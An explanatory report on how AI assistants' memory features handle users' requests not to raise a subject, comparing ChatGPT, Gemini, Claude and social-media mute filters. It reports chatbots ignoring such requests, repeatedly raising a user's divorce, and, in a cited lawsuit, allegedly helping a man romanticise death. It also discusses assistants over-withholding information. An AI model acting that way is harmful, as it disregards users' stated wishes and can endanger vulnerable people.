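# Clarifying the extent of a topic ban at the moment a user sets it

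## Why "don't bring this up" is ambiguous

People sometimes tell an AI assistant not to bring up a subject, such as a divorce or a dead parent. A topic ban like this is usually only a few words long, and it is meant to hold in later conversations as well as the present one. The Wall Street Journal reported a case in May 2026, in *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, which the Hindustan Times reprinted. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer and part-time city-council member in Utah, had told a chatbot about his wife and three children. After the couple separated, he had to tell it that too, so that it wouldn't include his wife in a future trip. The chatbot then kept bringing up the divorce. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin, and when he complained about a frustrating day at work, it attributed his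 stress to the divorce. He told it, "I wasn't trying to have you opine about my divorce at every chance," but by his account it "wouldn't let go of it." The Journal doesn't name the chatbot, but Futurism's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* retells the story and identifies it as ChatGPT.

His objection did not make clear what he had forbidden. He still wanted the chatbot to know about the divorce, since he had mentioned it to help get the trip right. He didn't rule out every mention either. "At every chance" is a complaint about frequency, and he told the Journal that he likes it when the chatbot reminds him how much he has on his plate. He eventually gave up on instructions, split different parts of his life between different chatbots and used an anonymous mode for anything sensitive. This is one man's recollection, without a transcript, so it shows that an ordinary objection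 can leave a lot unsaid but not how common the problem is.

### How a ban travels between chats

An assistant's service remembers a user by storing short written statements about them and giving these to the language model when a later chat begins. The model itself does not change. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models misuse such memories, writes the prompt as p = [M ‖ q], meaning the stored statements M joined to the user's new query q. In the simplest version, which the paper says many deployed systems use, the prompt includes every stored statement, whether or not it is relevant to the query.

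ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the system mostly wrote when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without being asked, and in June 2026 it announced a larger version in *Dreaming*. These memories hold instructions as well as facts. OpenAI's example of an instruction is "don't bring up Stan again", and ChatGPT now has a button for the same purpose. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. A user can therefore ban a subject in conversation while ChatGPT can still draw on years of email about it.

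The ban is one more sentence in the stored text, and the model has to interpret it afresh in every chat, usually while the user is thinking about something else. Storing the sentence does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, describes repeatedly telling ChatGPT to ask her questions one at a time. The instruction appeared among its memory entries in several wordings, but ChatGPT still did not follow it reliably. So when a banned subject resurfaces, the model may have misjudged the ban's scope (everything the ban covers), or it may have failed to obey a ban whose scope was clear. Clarifying the scope can help only with misjudgement.

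A stored ban also names the topic it forbids, which may make the model more likely to mention it. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes this happening even when the prompt told models to avoid the topic. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that an instruction against a word sometimes raised the probability of that word, but does not claim that this holds for all models. A longer and more careful ban might make the problem worse, since it puts more text about the subject in front of the model. Neither result concerns a bereaved user's stored preferences, so they are only a reason to test detailed bans.

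### What the words leave open

Suppose a user whose mother has died tells an assistant, "Don't bring up my mother." The request would be clear enough between friends, but as a rule for software it leaves five questions open: how broad the topic is, who may raise it, whether the assistant may use the information without mentioning it, in which settings the ban applies, and how long it lasts.

The most obvious ambiguity is breadth. The ban might cover only the mother as a person, or her illness and her house as well, or mothers in general. A ban on a word would be far easier to follow. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models play the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using certain other words. One small open model, gpt-oss-20b, complied 72.2% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it stopped using the forbidden words themselves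 and slipped only on related forms, such as using "motherly" when "mother" is banned. A program can check for such words, but it can't check for a subject as easily, because a loss can affect many parts of a person's life. A test profile in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) includes a baking bowl inherited from a younger sister, a balcony from which the user can hear children playing, and a long detour on the way to work that avoids the site of a collision. The profile files these details separately, under personal, housing and schedule, and a filter for the word "sister" would catch the bowl but miss the detour.

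It is also unclear who may raise the subject. "Bring up" normally refers to whoever starts, which suggests that the user can still ask about her mother and get an answer. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, applies that rule in one test, where the system had to answer helpfully without mentioning an event such as a divorce or bereavement unless the user talked about it. Eight combinations of model and memory scored between 38.0% and 77.3%. The life events were synthetic and the test did not depend on the user having banned anything, so the scores measure tact without instructions. The rule is also the researchers' choice, and some people who say "don't bring up my mother" would want only a short factual reply even when they mention her first. Nor does the rule cover third parties, such as a friend whose condolence message the assistant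 has to summarise.

Taken literally, a ban on mentioning a fact still permits silent use, which means letting the fact shape an answer without mentioning it. Del Rosario wanted this for his trip, and a bereaved user might welcome it too. But it can go wrong without anybody noticing. In the Journal's example, a user mentions money worries once and weeks later gets career advice tilted towards higher-paying jobs, with no sign of why. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the paper, "It definitely steers," and added that nobody really knows how much.

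A fact can also be welcome in one setting and unwelcome in another. Del Rosario had told the chatbot that he was trying to lose weight, but he resented the reminder when he asked for restaurants on a trip, because he didn't intend to diet while away. Joshi would like to tell an assistant to use her health conversations when she explicitly asks for health advice and never for work tasks. That rule specifies both the setting and who raises the subject. Models are poor at making these distinctions on their own. Across 18 models, Pulipaka and colleagues report a median failure rate of 53% on queries where memories from one area of life could intrude on another. They had searched for cases likely to provoke the failure, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

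Duration is the easiest to overlook because the request gives no end date. The user may have meant this week, until the estate is settled, or for good. Memory systems already have trouble with preferences that lapse. When Jiang and colleagues tested expired interests, the best setup still relied on the outdated interest in 25.7% of cases and the worst in 51.4%. In those cases, the user could see something irrelevant on the screen and object. When a ban outlasts its purpose, the assistant keeps leaving the topic out, and few people will notice.

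### Two kinds of error

An assistant that guesses at the scope of a ban can under-block, raising something the user meant to exclude, or over-block, withholding something the user would have wanted. Suppose it estimates the probability that the user meant to exclude each possible mention, and withholds the mention when that probability passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces under-blocking but increases over-blocking.

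The right threshold for withholding depends on how harmful each error is. If an unwanted mention does harm U and a wrongly withheld one does harm O, the assistant should withhold whenever the probability p that the ban covers the mention is greater than O / (O + U). If an unwelcome reminder of the dead mother is nine times as bad as a missing recipe, the assistant should withhold anything with more than a 10% chance of being covered, which would make it very quiet. User feedback will tend to make it even quieter, because users see and resent every unwanted mention but hardly ever learn what was wrongly withheld.

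The benchmarks give some idea of how firm the trade-off is. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 queries for which memory was clearly useful, so that a model could not look safe just by ignoring everything it had stored. Performance on these queries was only weakly related to performance on the intrusion cases. GPT-5.2 intruded least, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories. Jiang and colleagues tested when an assistant should write to the user unprompted. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89.4% at staying quiet when there was no reason to write, but 10.4% at warning the user of a likely mistake. GPT-5.5, given the full history, scored 47.2% and 12.5%, so it interrupted much more readily but was hardly better at giving warnings. Models evidently differ in judgement as well as in caution, and better judgement can reduce both errors. But if the user's words fit two readings equally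 well, even a model with better judgement has to guess unless the user gives it more information.

### Eight borderline cases

"Don't bring up my mother" quickly leads to borderline cases, which are possible mentions that one reasonable reading of the ban forbids and another allows. On a narrow reading, the assistant must not start talking about the mother herself. On a wide reading, it must avoid anything likely to remind the user of her, no matter who raises it, and must not act on what it knows about her.

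| Possible mention | Narrow reading | Wide reading | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suggestion to phone her | Forbidden | Forbidden | Whether the ban concerns her or only her death |
| A Mother's Day reminder | Allowed if it does not refer to her | Forbidden | Breadth, duration |
| A recipe she taught the user | Allowed if it leaves her out | Forbidden | Breadth |
| A novel about grief | Allowed | Forbidden | Breadth |
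| The user's own question about probate, the legal settling of an estate | Full answer | General answer at most, without reference to her | Who may raise it |
| A friend's mother | Allowed | Forbidden | Breadth, setting |
| The hospital where she died | Allowed as a place | Forbidden | Breadth, setting |
| Quietly keeping the anniversary of her death free | Allowed | Forbidden | Silent use |

Even the suggestion to phone her, which looks like the one settled row in the table, is ambiguous. Given when the user spoke, somebody could fairly take the ban to be about the death, which wouldn't rule out "Why not give your mum a ring?" An assistant whose memory never recorded the death, or no longer holds it, could easily say that. It is probably the cruellest item in the table, and to prevent it, the assistant has to know that she has died.

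The wide reading defeats itself if applied to everything at once. To steer the user away from the hospital, the assistant has to remember and consult the fact that her mother died there, which is silent use. Protecting her from reminders as fully as possible therefore requires restricting the assistant's use of background knowledge as little as possible.

Few people would want either column as it stands. A user might want no suggestion to phone and no Mother's Day reminder, but still want a full answer about probate and the anniversary left free. The same user might have no view on the novel until one comes up. Eight yes-or-no decisions allow 256 combinations, and although many are silly, a five-word instruction can't specify which of the many sensible ones the user wants.

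Designers can narrow the possible readings in several ways when the user sets the ban. The assistant can ask a clarifying question about what the user intends, for instance whether it should still help with the estate. It can also describe a borderline example, such as mentioning the recipe, and ask whether the user would allow it. A strictness level lets the user choose how far the ban reaches, for example "less often" or "never". A list lets the user tick prewritten subjects. An expiry ends the ban on a set date or after a set period.

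Any device that makes a ban more precise may require the user to think about the subject she is trying to avoid. Choosing "never" from a menu takes a second but doesn't tell the assistant whether the ban covers the hospital. Setting an expiry date means estimating when she will be able to bear mention of her mother. Examples tell the assistant most about what she means, but the one that would best prevent the phone suggestion is itself a sentence about phoning her mother. Asking about all eight cases in the week of the funeral would mean bringing up her mother eight times. If the assistant asks nothing, though, the user discovers the scope through its mistakes, at moments she did not choose. Which is worse depends partly on how much such questions distress people, which is an empirical question.

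## ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" and its counterparts

When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, it also gave users a button for banning a topic. The button is in the memory summary, a settings page where ChatGPT describes in prose what it has gathered about the user, under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, individual entries have two options, "Make a correction" and "Don't mention this again". To ban a topic, the user opens Settings, then Personalization, then Memory, highlights the detail and selects the second option. On its help page, OpenAI mentions no follow-up question, choice of strictness level or expiry.

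OpenAI says that selecting the "Don't mention this again" option "reduces future references to the information" and does not delete the original source. This is weaker than the absolute ban the label suggests. The cautious wording is probably accurate, since there is no guarantee that a language model that interprets its instructions afresh in every chat will never mention something. But OpenAI puts this wording on a help page, which someone who has just clicked on a painful sentence is unlikely to read.

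### What the click leaves open

The highlighted words are the only indication of how broad the user means the ban to be, and ChatGPT wrote them. Suppose the summary reads, "She is settling her late mother's estate and hopes to sell the house by spring." A user who bans that sentence may mean the death, the estate, the house or all three, and she may well want help with the sale. OpenAI also says the summary can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually, so the topic she wants to ban may not be there to highlight. A death in the family might well be omitted as unsuitable.

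A second route starts from a reply. When ChatGPT has drawn on personal context, a list called Sources may appear underneath, showing items such as the past chat or email it used. The user can open a source, delete the chat, or mark the source as relevant or not relevant. A bereaved user may not want to hear about an email from the hospital precisely because it is relevant to her week, so these labels suit her poorly. OpenAI also warns that Sources may not show everything that shaped a reply, so she may not be able to object to every influence this way.

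OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT may discuss the subject again when the user asks about it. "Reduces future references" could describe an assistant that answers normally when a user brings up the mother she asked it not to mention, or one that turns evasive.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT may still use a fact it has been told not to mention. Under the heading "Ask ChatGPT not to mention something", OpenAI presents two methods as equivalent: selecting the button, or telling ChatGPT not to use the information in future responses. But ChatGPT can use a fact without mentioning it. Futurism repeats the complaint of a British immigrant to the United States to whom ChatGPT kept recommending British-style pubs. ChatGPT could stop mentioning that he was British and still recommend the pubs. He needed it to stop using the fact, whereas Del Rosario wanted it to take his separation into account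 without mentioning it. OpenAI also says that memory can shape the web searches ChatGPT runs, so a banned fact could supply the search terms without appearing in the answer.

For the user whose mother has died, the button is quick to use, but she first has to open a summary of her own life and read down to the sentence about her mother. If she bans the sentence "Her mother died in March", ChatGPT should then mention the death less. But the recipe may be in another part of the summary, and the hospital's name may be in her email, which the ban leaves in place. If she asks about probate, the model has to infer whether the ban applies to subjects she raises herself. ChatGPT can avoid suggesting that she phone her mother if it still has access to the fact of the death, but the suggestion becomes more likely if the ban hides that fact from the model.

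Users who want more certainty than "reduces" implies have to delete the information or isolate it. OpenAI provides several separate controls for this, each of which leaves some information in place.

| Control | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise replies | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Delete a chat | The chat is gone as a source | Any separate memory that ChatGPT saved from it |
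| Disconnect an app, such as Gmail | No further access to the app | Past chats that already used its content |
| Start an unpersonalised temporary chat | No memories or custom instructions in that chat | Everything, for all other chats |
| Use project-only memory | Chats inside and outside the project can't refer to each other | Everything within the project |
| Turn Memory off | No personalisation from memory | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may build new memories if the user turns it on again |

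None of these controls can find material by subject. To remove everything about her mother, the user would have to track down each relevant chat, file and email, and so go through the very subject she wanted to avoid. Separating projects is more promising where that option is available. She could keep everything about the estate in one project, and chats elsewhere could not refer to it. This would ban the topic outside the project and allow it inside, but only if she had sorted her conversations that way.

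### Putting the ban in words

In its June post, OpenAI says that users can also use the summary page to tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. The button doesn't let them specify when. In a text box, the bereaved user could write, "Don't bring up my mother unless I do. Keep helping with the estate, and ask me again in the spring." With that instruction, the user decides who may raise the subject, makes one exception and sets a time for review.

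But an empty box doesn't prompt her for any of this, and many people will probably write something closer to OpenAI's own example, "don't bring up Stan again". OpenAI classes that sentence as an instruction for how ChatGPT should respond, but it doesn't identify Stan, who might be a former partner, a dead dog or the user's manager. If he is the manager, the user will eventually want help preparing for a performance review, and ChatGPT will have to decide whether it can name him. A friend would know which Stan the user meant and roughly why. ChatGPT may be able to work it out from past chats, but then its inference sets the scope of the ban, and OpenAI doesn't describe any step where the user sees that inference.

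OpenAI says users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. If she asks after setting the ban, the answer might show how ChatGPT recorded it, but it would also put the subject in front of her again. She could instead write the ban into her custom instructions, a separate setting for direct guidance to the model. Her wording should be safer there, because the information ChatGPT derives from past chats can change as it updates what it treats as most useful to remember.

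### Whether assistants obey

OpenAI has tested how well ChatGPT follows remembered preferences, and it describes the test in the same part of the post as the Stan example. It compared the saved notes of 2024, the notes combined with the first version of its background process in 2025, and the third version of that process in 2026. It scored each system on recalling facts, following preferences and keeping up with the passage of time.

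The Decoder reports that the preference score rose from 31.4% to 71.3% with the new system, but doesn't say whether the lower score is from 2024 or 2025. It gives recall scores for all three years (41.5%, 67.9% and 82.8%) and reports that timeliness rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. Of the three abilities, the new system was therefore weakest at following preferences, and it still failed more than a quarter of that test.

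In OpenAI's worked example of a preference test, a user has said that she is vegetarian and later asks for meal suggestions, and the evaluation checks whether the model uses its memory to offer vegetarian dishes. With a topic ban, success often means leaving a stored fact out, which is much harder to interpret because a model would also pass if it had forgotten Stan entirely or had no reason to mention him. The example also doesn't test whether the model worked out how far an instruction reached, since "vegetarian" has a fairly settled meaning.

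A good total could also hide poor results on bans. If bans made up a tenth of the preference questions, the model could fail every one and still score 71.3% overall by getting 79.2% of the others right. The improvement is encouraging for people who want ChatGPT to remember their diet, but it is little evidence of whether ChatGPT understood what "Stan" covers.

OpenAI's idea of a good answer may even make topic bans harder to follow. In its sample reply about a trip to Singapore, ChatGPT opens by listing what it knows, including the user's need for strong air conditioning to sleep, and later explains a restaurant choice by the user's dislike of cramped solo seating. OpenAI presents this as an improvement on a generic itinerary, and for that user it probably is. But an assistant that recites personal details to show it is helpful has a habit that a topic ban must override.

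Google has been more open about its assistant, Gemini, failing to follow users' instructions, though it gives no rates. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists "overlooking corrections" among the limitations of the system that lets Gemini draw on a user's email, photos and other Google data. In its example, a user tells Gemini, "I don't usually eat steak," and a week later it suggests a steakhouse. Venkatachary says this often happens with more ambiguous prompts, and this one is ambiguous because "usually" leaves room for the occasional steak. Gemini may have lost the correction, or it may have kept it and read it loosely. The user can't tell which from the suggestion.

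Two tests from the previous section come close to measuring whether a model obeys a stored ban. But the forbidden words in the Taboo experiment were part of the game the model was playing at the time, and the users in the life-events test of *PersonaMem-v3* had banned nothing. A direct test would store a ban in one chat and then set tasks in later chats where the subject would naturally come up. Running the same tasks without the ban would show how many mentions it had prevented. To distinguish a model that disobeys a ban from one that misjudges its scope, the testers would also have to ask users beforehand which borderline cases they meant to exclude. Otherwise, they might mark a model wrong for mentioning the recipe when the ban allowed it.

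### Gemini

Google told the Wall Street Journal that Gemini has a feature for blocking specific information from resurfacing. Google's pages describe several similar controls, but none of them is a "do not mention" button.

One counterpart is a default that applies to everybody. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, writes that Gemini aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as the user's health, but will discuss that data if the user asks. Google has thus decided who may raise the subject, which OpenAI leaves open, without asking users. The rule covers only assumptions, so it doesn't stop Gemini from mentioning a diagnosis the user has told it about. Health is the only example Woodward gives, so it isn't clear that a divorce would count as sensitive data. He says in the same post that Gemini may struggle with relationship changes like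 divorces.

Gemini also takes instructions in the user's own words. The examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car." A user can type a ban into the same box, and edit or delete it later. Google lists no fields for breadth, strictness or duration, and its on-off switch covers all the saved information together. A user who has told Gemini never to mention her mother, but wants to talk about her for one evening, must either rewrite the ban or switch off all her saved information.

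A newer page, also called the memory summary, shows subscribers a list of what Gemini has gathered about them. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* explains that users can rewrite or delete any line, or type a request in a box at the bottom. Dnews' *Το Google Gemini διαθέτει πλέον τη λειτουργία «Memory summary»* quotes Google, in Greek, as saying that Gemini may ask clarifying questions when a request is unclear, to keep the summary accurate. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* also reports that Gemini asks follow-up questions about unclear requests.

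The stated purpose is accuracy, which probably limits what Gemini will ask. One of the sample requests in Dnews is to delete an old phone number from memory. If Gemini has stored two numbers, it can ask which one to delete, and the answer resolves the request. "Remove my mother" could prompt a similar question about which lines to delete. But the summary's accuracy doesn't depend on whether Gemini may still mention her when a friend's message does, or on how long it should avoid mentioning her. Neither outlet gives an example of a question Gemini has asked, so it is hard to know how often it asks. Still, Google has put a clarifying question where a user edits what the assistant remembers, and the same dialogue could include a question about scope.

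Deleting a line removes less than users may expect. TechRadar points out that the original conversation remains. For information from a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. If they do only one of these, Gemini may still find the information in the app or in an old chat. To stop Gemini from using one email about a hospital, a user would have to disconnect Gmail entirely.

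Even a perfectly worded ban works only if the assistant recognises the banned subject. Venkatachary says that Gemini sometimes misidentifies family roles, and can take a mother for a grandmother when an email is ambiguous. Under a ban on the mother, that mistake would let the email through. If the assistant instead took the grandmother for the mother, it would avoid mentioning her even when her ninetieth birthday was coming up.

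### Claude and sensitive topics

By default, Anthropic's assistant, Claude, doesn't save memories about subjects like the user's health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. If the user turns on a setting called "Include sensitive topics in memory", Claude can save such memories and notifies the user each time it does. Claude sorts the rest of its memory into topics. The user can delete a topic or edit it by describing a change.

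For some users, this default makes a ban unnecessary, without any effort or distress on their part. It may not help with divorce and bereavement, the two most common examples in this report. Neither appears in Engadget's list, although the list may be incomplete. A mother's final illness is a health matter, but it concerns her health, not the user's. Claude might therefore decline to remember a user's own depression but still remember that the user's mother has died.

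A ban on a health subject may lapse when the chat ends, because the ban itself contains sensitive health information. Suppose a user who has had a miscarriage tells Claude never to bring it up. If Claude applies its default against saving such information to instructions as well as to facts, it won't save the ban. This is an inference from how Engadget describes the default, and Engadget doesn't discuss bans.

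The lapse could do harm even though Claude wouldn't have saved the miscarriage either. Claude might have saved related facts that look innocuous, such as a half-decorated nursery or a plan to take leave in the autumn. The filter would have discarded the only sentence that explained why Claude should be careful with those facts, so Claude could ask how the nursery is coming along.

Turning on the setting for sensitive topics might let Claude save the ban, but it would also let Claude record more about the user's health, religion and politics, which is a lot of privacy to give up for one instruction. Engadget quotes Anthropic as saying that people on an older version or the mobile app won't see the notice, and that Claude won't save the sensitive topic there. A ban typed in the mobile app could therefore fail to last even with the setting on, and the user wouldn't be notified.

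Users can also write in the profile section of Claude's memory menu, which Engadget recommends for information that Claude should remember across all its tools. A vaguer wording, such as "Don't ask about the nursery or my plans for the autumn," might get past the filter because it names no medical fact. It also covers the most likely mistakes, but the user has to foresee them. A better design would exempt bans from the filter, or store them separately, where Claude could use them only to avoid the topic.

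### Where to keep the ban

Every service that honours a topic ban has to keep some record of it. OpenAI doesn't say how ChatGPT does this, but there are two simple possibilities. The service could remove the banned detail from M, the stored statements that the model receives with each query, or it could keep the detail in M and add the ban as another statement.

Removing the detail avoids the pink-elephant effect, in which an instruction against a subject makes the model more likely to mention it. It also prevents the model from silently using the detail, but leaves it without information it may need. Venkatachary gives the example that Gemini sometimes lacks information about a divorce or a death in the family, and might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. Adding the ban to M instead lets the model avoid suggesting a call to the user's dead mother and keep the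 anniversary free, but it also puts the forbidden subject in the model's context in every chat that loads the ban.

The ban also doesn't delete the past chats from which ChatGPT's background process builds its memory. If the service only removed the sentence about the mother, the process could add it back the next time it ran. To prevent that, the service needs a lasting note of what it must not write, and the note has to identify the mother somehow.

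A sensible compromise might keep the fact that the user's mother has died available to the model, but withhold the illness, the hospital and the date of the funeral. The service can only divide the facts this way if it has some idea of the ban's scope. Because the button doesn't ask the user about scope, somebody at the company, or the model itself, has to decide it on the user's behalf.

The record can also appear in places the user didn't expect. Engadget reports that Gemini keeps a dated history of changes to the memory summary. This is useful for catching errors, but a user who deletes a line about her divorce may leave a dated record of the deletion.

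Showing sources raises a similar difficulty. Woodward says that Gemini will try to reference or explain the personal information it used, so that the user can verify it. If an assistant quietly keeps the anniversary of the death free and then explains why, it has mentioned the mother. If it hides the explanation, the user can't discover that a banned fact is affecting her calendar. Google has a milder form of disclosure for instructions that users have saved themselves. When Gemini uses them, the words "Your saved info" usually appear below the reply. From a label like that, the user can see that something she stored has shaped the answer, without having it named, and she can look further. But a user with thirty saved items won't know which one was responsible.

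### Emergencies

OpenAI says that turning off Memory or personalisation doesn't disable "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations". The same exception applies to temporary chats. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also covers subjects banned with "Don't mention this again", but it almost certainly does, since that button only reduces references and the exception remains even when Memory is off entirely.

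The case for an exception is strong. A user who took an overdose last year might tell ChatGPT never to bring it up, then ask months later how many of a certain tablet it is safe to take. The question is ordinary by itself, but her history makes it alarming. If ChatGPT could not consult that history, following her instruction could put her in serious danger.

Stored context doesn't automatically make such a conversation safer. Futurism describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who took his own life after long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT. According to Futurism, the chat logs show that in his last conversation the chatbot referred to earlier talk of his childhood and interests as it helped him romanticise death. The family argues that the memory of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired, created a deeper intimacy and made the product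 more dangerous. These are allegations, and that memory served personalisation, which OpenAI keeps separate from safety uses. Still, "we may use this in an emergency" could mean very different things. The service might use the overdose only to recognise the danger and then answer without referring to it, or the assistant might raise it directly. Silent use may be compatible with what the user asked for, but raising the overdose openly breaks the ban. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify which to expect.

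A user should learn of the exception when she sets the ban, because that is when she decides how much to rely on the ban. If she believes that "don't mention this again" is absolute, and the assistant then raises her past overdose during a crisis, she may feel betrayed and close the chat just when it might have helped. If she had known about the exception, she could have accepted it, deleted the old conversations, or never told the assistant about the overdose in the first place. A help page doesn't give her that choice, because she has no reason to look for the exception there.

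Telling her also has a drawback. To explain what a "high-risk situation" is, the assistant may have to talk about suicide to somebody who only wanted to stop hearing about her mother. A short general sentence, such as "I'll leave this out unless I think someone may be in danger," would avoid most of that. It adds a few seconds to setting the ban, requires no answer, and is more accurate than the button's label.

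## Muted words on social media: scope fields and expiry dates

ChatGPT's button gives the user nothing to fill in. On most social networks, by contrast, a user fills in a short form to mute a word and so hide other people's posts that contain it. Depending on the network, she chooses where the mute applies, whose posts it covers, what happens to a matching post and how long the mute lasts. A request to a chatbot such as "Don't bring up my mother" leaves similar questions open.

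### Three forms

On X, formerly Twitter, the user enters one word, phrase, username, emoji or hashtag at a time. According to X's *How to use advanced muting options*, she can mute it in her Home timeline (the main feed), in her notifications or in both. For notifications, she can apply the mute to everyone or only to people she doesn't follow. She then sets the mute to last 24 hours, 7 days, 30 days or forever (the default).

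Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, has the most detailed form of the three. Its user guide lists five places a filter can apply: the home timeline and lists, notifications, public timelines, conversations, and profiles. The user also chooses whether the filter matches only whole words. According to Mastodon's developer documentation, a filter by default covers a matching post with a warning that shows the filter's title, and the user can still open the post. The filter can instead blur the post's media or hide the post entirely. Temporary filters last from 30 minutes to a week, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *How to use filtering and muting to hear less discussion*. Filters are again permanent by default, as the unofficial guide Fedi.Tips notes.

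The form on Bluesky, another alternative to X, is simpler. According to All Things How's *How to moderate your feed on Bluesky*, it offers the same four durations as X and lets the user exempt people she follows. She can mute a word in text and tags or in tags only, and Bluesky then hides matching posts from her feed, as the digital-rights group EFF explains.

| Part of the scope | X | Mastodon | Bluesky |
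|---|---|---|---|
| What matches | A word, phrase, username, emoji or hashtag | One or more words or phrases, with optional whole-word matching | A word in text and tags, or in tags only |
| Where | Home timeline, notifications or both | Any of five places | The feed |
| Whose posts | Everyone's, or for notifications only those of people the user doesn't follow | Everyone's | Everyone's, or only those of people the user doesn't follow |
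| How completely | Removed | Behind a warning, media blurred, or hidden | Hidden |
| How long | 24 hours, 7 days, 30 days or forever | 30 minutes to a week, or permanently | 24 hours, 7 days, 30 days or forever |

Each choice settles part of the ban's scope without requiring the user to give a reason. Someone avoiding a football result fills in the same fields as someone avoiding reminders of her mother's death.

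The choice of place also partly settles who may raise the subject. Posts arrive in a home timeline unasked, but a user chooses to open somebody's profile. If she leaves "Profiles" unticked on Mastodon, the filter keeps mentions of her mother out of her home timeline, but she can still visit her aunt's page and read what her aunt wrote. The tick boxes therefore let her set a rule close to "don't bring it up unless I do".

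The choice of whose posts to mute is cruder, because following someone is a poor guide to whether their posts will hurt. Exempting people the user follows makes sense against abuse, which often comes from strangers, but after a bereavement it may hide harmless posts and show painful ones. A stranger's post about his own mother might not bother a woman whose mother has died, while a post about their mother from her sister, whom she follows, could ruin her day.

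X also doesn't apply muted words to mobile notifications that a user has requested for a particular account's posts. If she has muted "mum" everywhere the form allows but gets notifications for her sister's posts, her phone could still show her one about their mother.

The strictness of a Mastodon filter, which can hide posts behind a warning or hide them completely, affects what a user can recover later. If she removes a filter that uses warnings, the posts behind them become visible again. With complete hiding, the server never delivers matching posts to her home feed or notifications, so she may not get them back. The Nexus of Privacy recommends starting with warnings, checking what the filter catches and switching to complete hiding once it works. Every warning displays the filter's title, though, so a user who calls her filter "Mum" will read that word each time it hides something. A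 title such as "Filter 3" would avoid this.

### Words and subjects

All these forms are precise about everything except the subject. The software compares strings of characters, which makes a mute predictable, but people who mute a word usually want to avoid what it refers to. Unless the user turns on whole-word matching, a Mastodon filter for "mum" will also hide posts containing "minimum" and "maximum". With whole-word matching on, it will miss "mums". Mastodon also searches content warnings, poll options and picture descriptions, so the filter would catch a photograph described as "Mum in the garden", but not the same photograph if its only text was "A year without her".

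People who rely on word filters report that they sometimes miss unwanted content and sometimes hide too much. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of disabled people's experience of hate on social media, one participant described "constantly updating" her filters with new variations of an ableist phrase. Another found that a preset filter on the streaming site Twitch hid words he didn't consider offensive. A third filtered keywords from a comment that a pornographic account kept posting, but the comments still came through. Most participants had never used word filters.

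### The work of maintaining a filter

Shagun Jhaver, who studies online moderation at Rutgers University, has led two studies of what this work is like for users. For the first, he and his colleagues held interviews between October 2020 and April 2021 with 19 people who make videos and other content for sites such as YouTube, Twitch and TikTok. Their audiences ranged from under 500 subscribers to over 100,000, and the researchers deliberately recruited more people from groups that face frequent harassment. Jhaver and Amy Zhang describe the results in *Tools Against Harassment*, published by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred.

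The creators used word filters to remove comments from their pages for everyone, rather than to hide a subject only from themselves, but they had the same trouble deciding what to enter. One had built up more than 100 phrases, some of them alternative spellings. Three avoided filters because they feared losing harmless comments. Twelve of the 19 wanted to see how many comments each filter caught and to inspect them, and 15 wanted to group related phrases. The platforms offered little more than a text box. Jhaver says in Rutgers University's *FilterBuddy tool is designed to protect minority content creators from online hate* that users of many platforms can't even search the rules they have already set.

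The researchers then built FilterBuddy. Before a YouTube creator adds a phrase to her filter, the tool shows her which past comments it would catch. One participant was about to filter a swear word, but changed her mind when she saw that it would catch a friend's amusing comments. FilterBuddy also has ready-made lists, such as one of misogynistic phrases, that creators can import and edit. A makeup creator valued these lists because she wouldn't have to think up words that people might use against her. Eight creators tried the prototype and responded well, but the report includes no measure of whether their filters became more accurate.

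The later study is closer to a topic ban, because it concerns what people hide from their own feeds. For *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 active social media users for about 80 minutes each. Participants tried out four controls on a simulated feed of 30 Twitter comments, already rated for toxicity, and talked through what they were doing. The controls were a word filter, an on-off switch for toxic comments, and two five-level sliders that looked alike. Each step on the intensity slider removed the next most toxic group of comments, while each step on the proportion slider removed another five toxic comments at random.

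Participants generally understood the word filter at once, but found it tiring and too rigid. One said it was a lot of work to think of every word that might be offensive, and that she felt very uncomfortable typing a racial slur to block it. Another doubted he could specify in advance what would upset him. An Australian pointed out that a word that's a serious insult elsewhere is often harmless where he lives. Several had little patience for settings of any kind. One woman used social media to relax on her lunch break and didn't want to spend the break "customizing or engineering".

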